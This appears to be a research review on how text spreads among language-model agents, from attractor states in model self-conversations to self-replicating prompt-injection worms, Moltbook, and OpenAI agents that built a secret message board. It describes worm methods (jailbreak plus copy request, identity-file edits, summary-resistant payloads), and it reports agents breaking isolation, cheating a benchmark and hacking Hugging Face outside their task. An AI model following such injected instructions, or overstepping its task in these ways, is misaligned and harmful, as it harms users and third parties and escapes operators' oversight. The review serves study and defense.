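Researchers disagree about how much of human cultural history selection explains. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, describe two schools. The Californian school assumes that natural selection applies to cultural traits as it does to genes. The Parisian school follows the anthropologist Dan Sperber's cultural attraction theory, which gives selection a less central role. According to Sperber, people change what they pass on and tend to change it in similar directions, so a story can drift toward a stable form, called an attractor, from many different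 starting points. Perez, Léger and colleagues also had a chain of 50 language-model agents retell stories. The stories stayed in one region of meaning from the 14th retelling to the 41st, though this was a single chain.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured attraction more systematically. A model rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it, and a fresh copy of the same model did the same to the result, for 50 steps. The researchers used six models and 20 starting texts, ran each combination five times, and tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a line,

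final value = I + s × initial value

Differences between the starting texts survive in full if s is 1 and disappear if s is 0. The attractor's position is I / (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. In an invented example where difficulty is measured in years of schooling, I is 10 and s is 0.2. A text that starts at level 5 ends at 11, and one that starts at 30 ends at 16. Further chains would bring both closer to the attractor's position, 12.5.

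Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity, for example, quickly fell almost to zero, whatever the starting text. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. For agents, this suggests that attraction is weaker when they summarize notes than when they write freely to each other. The method tracks properties rather than wording, so two chains can reach the same difficulty with completely different words.

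### How to tell attraction from selection

To separate the two, an experimenter first needs to know what a model does to a request in a single rewriting. One could give it many notes, half of which ask to be kept, and count how often the rewritten note gains or loses the request. Call the rate of gain a and the rate of loss b. If hosts keep and forward both kinds of note equally often, the share of notes with a request, x, settles at a / (a + b). If the request also gives a note a growth advantage σ, the share changes according to

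dx/dt = σx(1 − x) + a(1 − x) − bx

In Solé and colleagues' equation for two variants, if a is 0.01 and b is 0.04, 20% of notes end up with a request when requests have no advantage, and 45% do when the advantage, σ, is 0.05. Someone who had measured a and b beforehand could therefore attribute the first 20 points to attraction and the other 25 to selection.

The second stage would start a soup with equal numbers of both kinds of note, and software would delete notes at random. In a control run, a neutral sentence of the same length would replace each request. Tracing the ancestry of a common text would help distinguish selection from attraction. Under selection, most copies should descend from a few early ones, as happened to the prompts in the market experiment of Pilgrim and colleagues, whereas under attraction, unrelated texts should arrive at the same wording independently. One could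 also replace the model partway through, since a text that is common only because one model tends to write it should give way to whatever the new model tends to write.

Nobody did this in Munich, but the differences between models there suggest attraction. Guttenberg and Rosa's 2021 experiment has better controls. Small neural networks exchanged messages, and those whose messages drew attention reproduced more. Guttenberg and Rosa removed one ingredient at a time in runs of 10,000 steps.

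| Condition | Messages that exceeded 40 copies at once | Most copies of one message |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, three runs | 16, 21 and 43 | 446 to 496 |
| Different networks that never reproduce | 0 | 6 |
| Identical networks that never change | 9 | 153 |
| Different networks that reproduce without mutation | 0 | 25 |
| Full system without the built-in copying path, identical networks at the start | 4 | 454 |

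The built-in copying path, called a skip connection, carries an incoming message straight to the output. This makes copying the default, so some of the copying in this experiment came from the design. Without the skip connection, a few messages still became very common, but the variety disappeared.

The identical, unchanging networks most resemble agents that all run on one language model. Nine messages still became common among them. That could be selection, if the networks attended more to some messages than to others, or attraction, if they turned different messages into the same few. The control can't distinguish between the two. The number of common messages also stopped growing in that condition, while in the full system new ones kept appearing over 300,000 steps. Guttenberg and Rosa found that this turnover depended on the networks evolving to suit the messages, which language models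 in use do not do.

### Larger models in conversation

Models far more capable than the Munich ones, which were tiny by current standards, can also fall into loops, even though the largest Munich model took the longest to converge. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes conversations between two copies of the model, which were given little instruction beyond being told they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached cosmic unity, Sanskrit, strings of emoji or empty messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it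 had not intentionally trained the model for it.

The state also appeared in automated tests where the model had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Anthropic's Kyle Fish about these results, reports that it also occurred in exchanges that began as adversarial. But when Anthropic let the two copies end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase.

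Jake Eaton, who interviewed Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the state as a feedback loop. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) cite Scott Alexander's fuller version, in which each copy sends back a slightly stronger form of its partner's tendencies. A tendency that grew by 5% per turn would be more than four times as strong after 30 turns. This mechanism is plausible, but Ko and Geiping consider the phenomenon poorly understood.

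Later Claude models' conversations with themselves ended differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers the same kind of experiment on seven models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model.

| Model | Common end state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols, celebratory emoji | 32% |
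| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Exchanges of single emoji | about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop | 55% |

The bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. The setup stayed much the same while the models changed, so the end state seems to depend on the model. None of these states involves text containing instructions to copy it, and each conversation is a single lineage with no competing versions.

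Ko and Geiping tested whether this holds for other companies' models. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average for the topic. When two copies of the same model debated, the debates of different models started in a shared region and moved apart, each toward a region typical of its model. The same thing happened when the models had no side to defend, and repeated runs with new seeds ended in similar regions.

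One of their measures is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own end points, and they treat any score above 1 as separation. But that average equals the sum of the two models' spreads and the squared distance between their centers, so the score cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical end points would score 2. Gemini Flash's score of 4.08 shows clear separation, but four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence than this score.

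Their most useful result for agent networks comes from debates between different models. Over 17 pairs, the two sides finished on average 23.6% closer together than they did when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27% of the way toward its partners' usual end points, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do. Mixed debates also drifted in directions that neither model took when debating itself, so their end points aren't simple averages.

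A style can pass from one model to another without a request, and the model that changes least may determine the style of the rest, as TinyDolphin did when it turned the soup English. This resembles contagion, but what spreads is one model's own habit, which that model will produce again in its next conversation. The payloads that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred often turned to themes of resonance and persistence, which may likewise reflect the habits of the model that reworded them.

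On present evidence, attraction explains the self-conversation results better than selection does. Attraction may still help selection if models tend to add lines about keeping or sharing a note, since selection needs such variants, or hinder it if they tend to remove those lines. In the printed Munich texts, models seem more likely to remove them, but these are a handful of examples from small models trained as assistants.

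How a text spread matters to an operator who wants to get rid of it. If it spread because it contained instructions to copy it, deleting every copy ends it. If the models tend to write it anyway, it may reappear in the next long conversation, and the operator has to change the model, the model's instructions or the length of the conversation.

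## Self-replicating prompts written by attackers, 2024 to 2026

None of the texts that models settled on when reading their own output contained an instruction to copy the text. Security researchers have written texts that do, to find out whether ordinary language could act as a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without further help from its author. Their texts rely on prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in an email, document or web page so that a language model reading it follows them as if they came from its operator or user.

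### Morris II

Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, attacks email assistants that use retrieval. These assistants store every email. When the model drafts a message, the software finds the stored emails closest in meaning and adds them to the context window. Emails stay in the store without anyone deciding to keep them.

The payload in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) had three parts: a jailbreak (text meant to make a model ignore its usual rules), a request to reproduce the whole text in the output, and a task, listing private information from the other emails in the context. Each hop took four steps, and only the third depended on the request to reproduce the text. The software stored the incoming email, retrieval later picked it out, the model reproduced it in a draft, and the user sent the draft to someone whose assistant stored it in turn.

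Cohen and colleagues wrote the email program themselves and filled it with real messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Each mailbox held 100 emails and one copy of the payload. When the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received 20 stored emails as context, the payload was retrieved, was copied exactly and carried out its task in about 20% of replies. They concluded that it would reach a new assistant about once every five emails.

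That rate depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. When the software retrieves 20 of 101 stored emails, an average email has a 20% chance of being retrieved. In a mailbox of 5,000 the chance would be 0.4%, and a payload would have to resemble the user's current business to do better. Resemblance mattered a great deal in the tests. When the software retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it picked up a payload that opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron 77.1% of the time, and one that made the same request but opened with greetings 19.5% of the time.

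Models usually copied the payload once it was in their context. In a 20-hop test where every hop began with the payload already retrieved, the success rate stayed above 90% until the 11th hop, then fell to between 40 and 80% by the 20th, depending on how many other emails were present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the text almost every time at the end, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had dropped to 64%. The test counted only exact copies, so the true rates may be higher.

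Nothing in the experiment removed the payload, although a user would have seen it in the draft and might have deleted it. *Here Comes The AI Worm* calls the attack "zero-click", but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the label means only that the recipient doesn't have to click on anything. The attack still depends on an application that automatically stores incoming messages, retrieves them and feeds them to the model.

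Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that compares each draft with the emails that went into it and flags the draft if they overlap too much. In the main test, it caught every payload and wrongly flagged about one in 66 ordinary drafts. The filter detects copying regardless of what the text asks for. It would presumably be weaker against a payload that models reword at every hop, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

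### What the request adds

Morris II shows that a model will comply with a request to copy, but it doesn't test the same attack without that request. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compares the two. Its test applications have several agents working in sequence. The first reads an email, a PDF or a web page, and others, with roles such as summarizer, editor and writer, refine the result. The attacker controls only that first document.

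In the replicating version, the document contains instructions for the agent to drop its task, do what the attacker wants, and pass the whole text to the next agent. In the non-replicating version, the first agent is instructed to say "perform A", so the second agent receives an order to do A but no instruction to pass it on. For scams, false content and malicious links, an attack counted as successful if the last agent produced the harmful output without revealing the payload.

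The replicating version's advantage depended on how the agents communicated. When every agent could see the full message history, it succeeded 13.92% more often than the non-replicating version with GPT-4o and 209% more often, or about three times as often, with GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history from earlier agents, the replicating version's success rate fell by about 20%, but the non-replicating version rarely got past two agents.

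When agents share a message history, the software shows the first agent's words to all the others, so an instruction to copy them is partly redundant. Without a shared history, the text spreads only if each agent reproduces it. This suggests that selection for self-propagating instructions would be strongest where the software copies least, in systems whose agents write their own short messages to each other.

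Copying can also make an attack less effective. Data theft required at least three agents with different tools: one to read the document, one to fetch the records and one to write code to send them out. With three agents and a shared history, the replicating version did better, but as the number of agents grew, the non-replicating version overtook it by 8.48% on average. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to the extra work of reproducing the payload, which each agent can get wrong.

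The comparison comes close to testing the selection argument but falls short in three ways. The non-replicating version still contains a request to relay something once, so the experiment compares a single relay with indefinite copying. The researchers measured harmful output at the end of the chain and did not count copies. Each version also ran alone, so the figures show that one text did better than the other but not that it displaced it.

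### A request to be remembered

Lee and Tiwari's second experiment is closer to competition. They simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. Each agent stored its conversations as memories, and the software retrieved the three with the highest combined score for recency, relevance and importance. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10.

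The researchers tried the payload with and without a sentence telling the rating model to give it the top score. GPT-4o gave the payload an average of 1.94 over 100 ratings without the sentence and a 10 with it. In the town, the version without the sentence disappeared after three turns because agents' other memories outranked it. The version with the sentence infected all 10 agents of the smallest town in 4.7 turns and all 50 of the largest in about 10.7. When agents meet in pairs, the number of hosts can at most double each turn, so even perfect transmission would have needed four turns to reach 10 agents and six to reach 50.

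Here one added sentence determined whether a payload died out or took over, in a store where keeping one memory meant leaving out another. It raised R in the earlier formula from below 1 to above 1 by making hosts less likely to lose the text. This is the best evidence in the early work that a request to be kept can matter. But the competing memories were ordinary conversation with no such request, and the sentence worked because the model rating the memories followed instructions in them. It would not have worked in a store that ranked memories by age alone.

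Both experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old, in simulated applications. Lee and Tiwari did not put the payload into any public system.

### AgentWorm

By 2026, researchers could test similar payloads on software that people were using. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 prompt-based attacks, includes three AI worms. One is AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that spread between coding assistants through git repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep code and its history.

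In *AgentWorm*, first released in March as *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network with simulated chat channels. An infected agent tried to persuade a new one to write the payload into AGENTS.md, one of OpenClaw's identity files. If it succeeded, the new agent then had instructions to carry out a task at startup and to pass the payload on whenever it posted in a shared channel.

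Unlike in Morris II, where the software stored everything, the agent here had to decide to edit its own file, after up to eight turns of conversation and up to three attempts. Once the text was in the file, the software handled the rest. In 90 trials the payload was still in place after five restarts, but no one was reviewing the files, and an agent has little reason to question its own configuration.

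The revised study covers five models, three routes and three harmful tasks, with 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in all. A trial counted as a success only if the payload persisted, ran and spread. The overall success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Retries raised the rates considerably, since the same two models had rates of only 22% and 62% on the first attempt.

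The three routes differed in what agents had to copy. The success figures in the table cover all five models. The chain tests used 30 chains per route and ran up to five hops.

| Route | What the infected agent passes on | Success | Success at each further hop | Mean chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | an address where the payload is stored | 51% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Add-on package from OpenClaw's marketplace | a recommendation to install it | 82% | 96% | 4.8 |
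| Direct message | the payload itself | 55% | 74% | 3.0 |

When an agent passes on an address or a package name, the payload stays unchanged on a server. Agents that sent the payload directly had to write it out again, and it changed over successive hops even though the attack included a word-by-word check. A directive from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, the instructions grew vaguer, and these chains broke sooner.

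The payload sometimes spread without the agent carrying out its task. Kimi-K2.5 passed the payload on in 55% of trials but executed its task in only 48%, because it sometimes refused to run the command after restarting. When the researchers blocked the commands, four of the models still spread the payload in 70% of trials, compared with 76% before. Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 69% for gathering information about the host computer, 62% for wasting its resources and 57% for taking remote orders, although they claim that success doesn't depend on what the payload does. With 750 trials of each, a gap of 12 points is unlikely to be chance. Since success included carrying out the task, part of the gap may come from models refusing to carry out the task rather than refusing to copy the payload.

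Warnings in the agents' files worked less well than in the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, where a short warning made agents almost immune. The strongest of three warnings, which forbade agents to change their own files at the request of outsiders, lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Agents read the warning and the payload in the same file and often followed whichever was more specific. Confining all tools to a sandbox, a sealed environment from which changes never reach the real files, reduced the success rate to zero. The researchers found 50 backups and active setups on a public code-sharing site, and none had the sandbox switched on, though people who publish their settings may not be typical.

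Zhang and colleagues also projected how infection would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents if each met five others per cycle and operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle. In the long run, about 95% would be infected, even if all of them ran on Kimi-K2.5. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, 37% to 58% would still be infected, depending on the model. The five contacts are an assumption, and the infection rates come from quiet channels without bystanders. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, since other messages would dilute the payload and people might notice an odd request to change a file.

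### Payloads built to survive summaries

Rewording shortened AgentWorm's direct-message chains, and Zha and Wang set out to overcome this in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026). One language model proposed payloads, a second summarized or paraphrased them as an agent might, and a third judged whether the result would still lead an agent to keep it, forward it and act on it. The payloads from this loop survived summaries better than ordinary ones, though the study gives no figures for the improvement.

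Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent programs, whose names they withhold while the developers work on fixes. They used software to trace how each program handles files and found 31 places from which stored text can reach the model. Text from 26 of these places enters the user's part of the prompt, where models complied with it more often than in the system prompt. The most useful target for an attacker was a file that the agent consults on a schedule, like OpenClaw's heartbeat. An agent wrote the payload into that file, the software read it back at the next wake-up, and the agent's next message carried it to others.

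The payload completed three hops within each program, and three more in a chain that crossed between programs, with no human action after the first message. The two models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time, but the table of rates omits the number of trials. The details are not yet public, so nobody else can repeat the experiment.

In one of the study's tests, the researchers turned off messaging and file writing separately. Without messaging, the payload stayed in the agent's files but did not spread. Without file writing, it spread but did not last. An operator who restricts only messaging therefore still has a dormant payload in storage, and one who restricts only file writing still has a payload that lasts only as long as it keeps spreading.

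### A shipped product and an automated attacker

The nearest thing to a field test was Håkon Måløy's demonstration on Microsoft Copilot for Word, reported in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026). Instructions hidden in one document could lead Copilot to copy them into a new one, which then had the same effect when someone used it as a source. A person starts each round of copying by choosing a source document, but doesn't see the hidden text. Microsoft confirmed the behavior in March 2026, and two attempted fixes failed. Måløy published after 144 days, without the payload text.

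In September, OpenAI published a finding from GPT-Red, a model it uses to attack its other models. OpenAI says GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, this process produced injections that made an agent carry out an attack and copy the injection into its own emails, files or messages. The examples show one agent copying the text, with no chain of agents, and OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. OpenAI called this type of attack new, but Morris II seems to be an earlier example, and it is more unusual that a model found the attack.

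### Designed replication and selected replication

The demonstrations show that text can pass through several agents and survive restarts without a person forwarding it. They also support the claim that models will often comply with a request to keep or pass on a text, which was the least certain step of the selection argument. But this evidence comes from requests backed by jailbreaks, false authority or repeated persuasion, which are very different from a stray line in an agent's notes.

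These attacks don't show whether self-replicating prompts would arise without a designer, because people designed nearly all of them and could repair them when they failed. One defense Lee and Tiwari tried stopped every attack until they altered the payload by hand, and then 76% of attacks got through. AgentWorm did not work on Hermes Agent, a rival to OpenClaw, until its designers rewrote it. The new version succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw. Without a designer, such changes would have to come from accidental rewording, over many more hops than any of these experiments ran.

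Undesigned text could, however, spread at higher rates than those measured in the laboratory. Attackers want their payloads to do harm, and models are trained to refuse harmful instructions. An agent has much less reason to refuse a note whose only instruction is to include it in the next summary. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful payloads were harder to spread than benign ones.

Attackers also want things that selection for copying would not favor. In Lee and Tiwari's attack, the last agent in the line leaves the payload out of its answer so that the user won't notice it. This helps the attacker, but an instruction to stop copying would not help the text spread unless hiding it from the user kept other copies from being deleted.

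None of the studies released competing payloads into the same population, so none can show one displacing another. AgentWorm's web and package routes produced no variants because every agent fetched the same file. The direct route produced variants, but the researchers reported only that the variants got weaker. Chains of five hops would also give a better variant little time to replace the others.

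Automated searches fall somewhere between design and selection. Variants compete in Zha and Wang's loop and in the evolutionary search behind the payloads of Papadopoulos and colleagues, but the experimenters chose the score that determines which survive. GPT-Red may be closer to an undesigned origin. Cross reports that OpenAI is now making self-reproduction an explicit objective of GPT-Red's training. That suggests it wasn't one before, in which case copying was a by-product of a search that was still aimed at finding effective attacks.

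OpenAI's reports on misbehavior in its own models include a case with no attacker, highlighted by Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection. Models in training wrote injections into the summaries that replaced their full context. Those instructions were aimed only at the same agent's next context. To become self-propagating, they would also have to make the agent include them in its next summary.

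Experiments that replicate software, rather than text that other agents read and obey, are a separate subject. In the Palisade Research tests described in The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, an agent copied a model's weights to computers it had hacked. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a model steers a software worm.

No confirmed case of a self-replicating prompt spreading outside a demonstration has turned up in news reports or research papers up to early October 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise treats Morris II as proof of feasibility, not as a worm seen on public email systems. This is only weak evidence that nothing has spread, because a payload in plain language looks much like an agent's other notes, and a small outbreak would be noticed only if someone compared the files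 of several agents.

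## Agents on shared networks: Moltbook and the OpenAI agents' message board

In laboratory tests of spread, researchers plant a payload and arrange for agents to encounter it. In 2026, agents in two large groups read text from others in their group without researchers arranging it. One group used Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. The other was made up of OpenAI agents that found a way to leave each other messages while taking a security test. The evidence comes from records that researchers searched afterwards.

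### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like the forum site Reddit, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). Agents create topic forums, called submolts, where they post, comment and upvote posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents, though Papadopoulos and colleagues put the number that interacted at the site's peak in the tens of thousands.

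It is unclear how much of the text came from agents acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* states that no human users take part. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that agents post through a programming interface and "may operate autonomously". A person with access to an account could presumably send text through the same interface or tell an agent what to post. The security company Wiz called Moltbook a social network that "any human can control" in the title of a post cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Papadopoulos and colleagues, citing a study by Li, think that people running bots drove much of the behavior that seemed to emerge from the agents. None of these sources gives a percentage. But human involvement is more likely to exaggerate agent-to-agent spread than to hide it, because a person with several bots can make a text appear to be catching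 on.

Few studies have measured what agents on Moltbook took from each other. *When Agents Talk* (2026), which reviews the early research, mentions one group that saw signs of agents teaching each other and two that described individual agents. Some of those agents stood out because their posts were varied, while the rest of the posts were much alike. Posts could be alike because agents copied each other or because similar models were writing about similar situations. Press reports described agents reflecting on their tasks, their operators and the novelty of being watched, subjects that any agent on the site might come up with on its own.

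*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a finding by Wang and colleagues that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems. However, upvotes don't measure copying, and the Facebook study showed that a few texts can pull far ahead of the others even if their wording is no better.

### A search for self-propagating posts

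Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for payloads directly in 1.4 million Moltbook posts made up to March 18, 2026. They first removed every post that mentioned mbc-20, a digital token that spammers had been promoting, which halved the collection. They then searched the rest for keywords, such as phrases about reposting or changing an identity file, and found about 35,000 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something. That is roughly 0.3% of the posts left after the spam was removed.

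The researchers then looked for posts related to each attempt by comparing links and unusual words, shared runs of ten words, and overall meaning. All three methods found essentially the same clusters. In nearly every cluster, one account or a few accounts had written the vast majority of the posts, and everyone else stopped posting soon after those accounts did, so the attempts had spread less successfully than they first seemed to.

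The largest attempt advertised a submolt called m/askmoltys. Its text included instructions to post there, add the full invitation to all future posts, and save this rule in memory. Seven accounts posted it at equal rates, which suggests that one person ran them all. A few other agents followed the instructions, so the invitation could make one hop. Their posts soon stopped, although they should have continued after the seven accounts went quiet if the agents had saved the rule and kept to it. The researchers found no sign of a second hop.

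The one partial exception was Crustafarianism, a religion for agents with its own website. One account wrote most of the posts about it, but other agents posted more freely and continued briefly after that account slowed down. The religion's installation command replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory with its own text, so the agent did not have to copy anything itself. Even so, fewer than ten posts containing the command came from other agents. The religion was also popular with people, and some of its spread may have come from operators who saw the website.

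Papadopoulos and colleagues call their analysis rough. Its keywords pick out explicit requests, so it might miss a payload with subtler wording. The collection also contains only public posts, so it wouldn't show a note that an agent kept in its own files or passed on in a private message. The search is good evidence that no conspicuous payload took over Moltbook in its first seven weeks, but it can't rule out the milder and slower effect that the selection argument predicts.

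A request to copy also helps a post less on a site like this, where any post can reach any agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that flooding the site with automated posts would be an easier way to spread an idea. The mbc-20 campaign apparently did this, and its token appeared in half of the collection. Similarly, in Lee and Tiwari's experiments, a request to replicate helped GPT-4o agents only slightly when they could all see the full message history.

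### A simulated Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of such a site, called Clawstagram, to test spread without releasing a payload on a real one. Six agents running on Claude and Gemini models first filled it with ordinary posts. Each test had two phases. In the first, a new agent browsed the site while the payload was the latest post, and counted as infected if it wrote the payload into its files. The software then wiped the agent's context and moved the site's clock forward by two hours, adding new posts. In the second phase, the agent had to publish a post of its own that could infect the next agent.

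The researchers bred payloads for this setting as they had for agents that messaged each other directly, where the method had produced payloads that spread. Some of the posts infected a first agent, on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but none infected a second, even when the agents had empty identity files and when the payload did nothing more harmful than create a file declaring the agent part of a network.

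One reason was that agents were more skeptical of posts on a social network than of messages from an agent they were connected to. The other was that the payload was one post among many, and an infected agent's own post absorbed the themes of the rest. The six original agents had mostly written about consciousness, digital souls and continuity. After reading a payload that presented the copying as a welcome ritual for newcomers, one agent published a long reflection on what it means to arrive somewhere. The reflection mentioned the steps of the ritual as something to think about, but no longer contained instructions for the next reader. This resembles the attraction that Ko and Geiping observed when different models debated each other.

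The researchers had some success only when they removed the rewriting. They altered an installation script so that it replaced the agent's SOUL.md with an infected copy, much as Crustafarianism's command did. Posts by infected agents led about 60% of new agents to run the script on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% on GPT-5.4. The payload failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. By the 1/p rule, it would spread if each infected agent reached more than two others on Gemini 3 Flash, or more than 20 on GPT-5.4. A popular post could easily reach 20 agents. But the researchers tested this method over only one hop, and the simulation guaranteed that the new agent would come across the payload.

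Unlike Moltbook, the simulation also had few agents, and nobody else posted while the agent was browsing. The waking agent often recognized names it had seen before, which may have made another post seem pointless. The simulation's posts were also much less varied than Moltbook's. Papadopoulos and colleagues still think that spread was easier in the simulation than it would be on Moltbook, and the lack of second hops in the Moltbook collection supports this view.

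### The board that OpenAI's agents made

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed on August 5 that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the board.

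The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in parallel and meant to keep them isolated. But they all installed software from the same internal repository, where they could create folders and see the names of folders others had made. One agent put a request for help in a folder name, and others answered in the same way. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

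The board was a persistent store that no one curated. When the software reset an agent's container, the agent lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. METR's investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no case where one succeeded. Messages therefore competed only for attention, and not for survival as notes in a trimmed memory file would.

The agents left their messages as folder names in a very long list. The tool they used to read the list sorted it in reverse alphabetical order, so they began their messages with "zz" to make them appear at the top. The founder of the board may have taken the idea from a repository whose name happened to start that way. A message without the prefix would have been lost among millions of other entries, so the prefix's advantage came from the sorting, not from its meaning. This is close to what the selection argument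 describes. But METR selected its data by the prefix, so the data can't show whether agents tried other forms first or simply imitated the messages they saw.

### A shared cause as an alternative to copying

The agents had much in common before they read the board. METR estimates that about 95% of those involved in the attack ran on a single internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise attributes the incident mainly to the internal model. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. An agent with such a task had a reason to look for a way to cheat, and the shared repository was one of the few places to look. Many agents therefore already had the same aim when they reached the board.

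The boards also seem to have started independently several times. Agents in these runs had set up another board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder did not know about it. An earlier board had existed in June. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which the company says erased every message. New runs began on July 7, and agents were leaving each other messages again by the next day. If the erasure was complete, this second start can't have come from surviving messages, which points to attraction instead.

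Training may have made the tendency stronger. OpenAI reported that agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May, and one of its researchers told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. METR observed that agents often understood each other's messages even when these seemed too terse to make sense alone, perhaps because the agents were similar models working on similar tasks.

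METR traced the spread of personal mailboxes closely enough to see both independent invention and copying. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent made its own inbox, apparently independently. Both agents had run into the same problem, that the main list had grown too long. The second inbox received its first message from another agent about five hours after it was created. About eight hours after the second inbox appeared, a third agent set up a similar one, and within seven minutes a fourth agent inspected the third's inbox and copied the pattern. This was the earliest clear case of copying METR found, more than twelve hours after the first mailbox. Someone who saw only the finished board might have concluded that its many similar mailboxes all descended from one.

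### What agents did copy

A shared cause could explain why two agents both decide to look for passwords, but they are unlikely to find the same one by chance. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them, and the next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release files. Another agent repeated the method and posted its version. The share of agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Their reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task. They joined because it might reveal how the test was scored, which would help them cheat, and because they were inclined to help their peers. Their aim came mostly from the task, while news of a working method spread from agent to agent.

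Agents also handed over work in writing. About ten hours after the board was founded, a newcomer with the same task as the founder and a larger remaining budget asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent a file with its findings and ongoing projects, and the newcomer relied on it instead of repeating the checks. Here the request to pass on the text came from its reader, not from the text itself. The founder also told the newcomer that the scorer would reject proof obtained in the wrong way. Many agents wrongly believed this, as OpenAI had not switched on any such check. They could have got the idea from each other or from the published ExploitGym paper, which many of them had read.

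The newcomer became the board's main organizer. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Recipients often split an assignment into smaller ones and passed those on, so instructions traveled over several hops but changed at each one to suit the job. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Text on the board could therefore push an agent to act against its original task, but these requests were poorly suited to spreading further because many of the agents that complied crashed or ended their runs.

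Cryptographic signing is the best evidence that a practice outlasted the agents that began it. On July 13, after one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice from the earlier group's messages. METR did not follow this up because it happened after the period it had agreed to study. The practice spread because it solved a problem with impersonation, and METR's description doesn't suggest that agents had to be asked to copy it.

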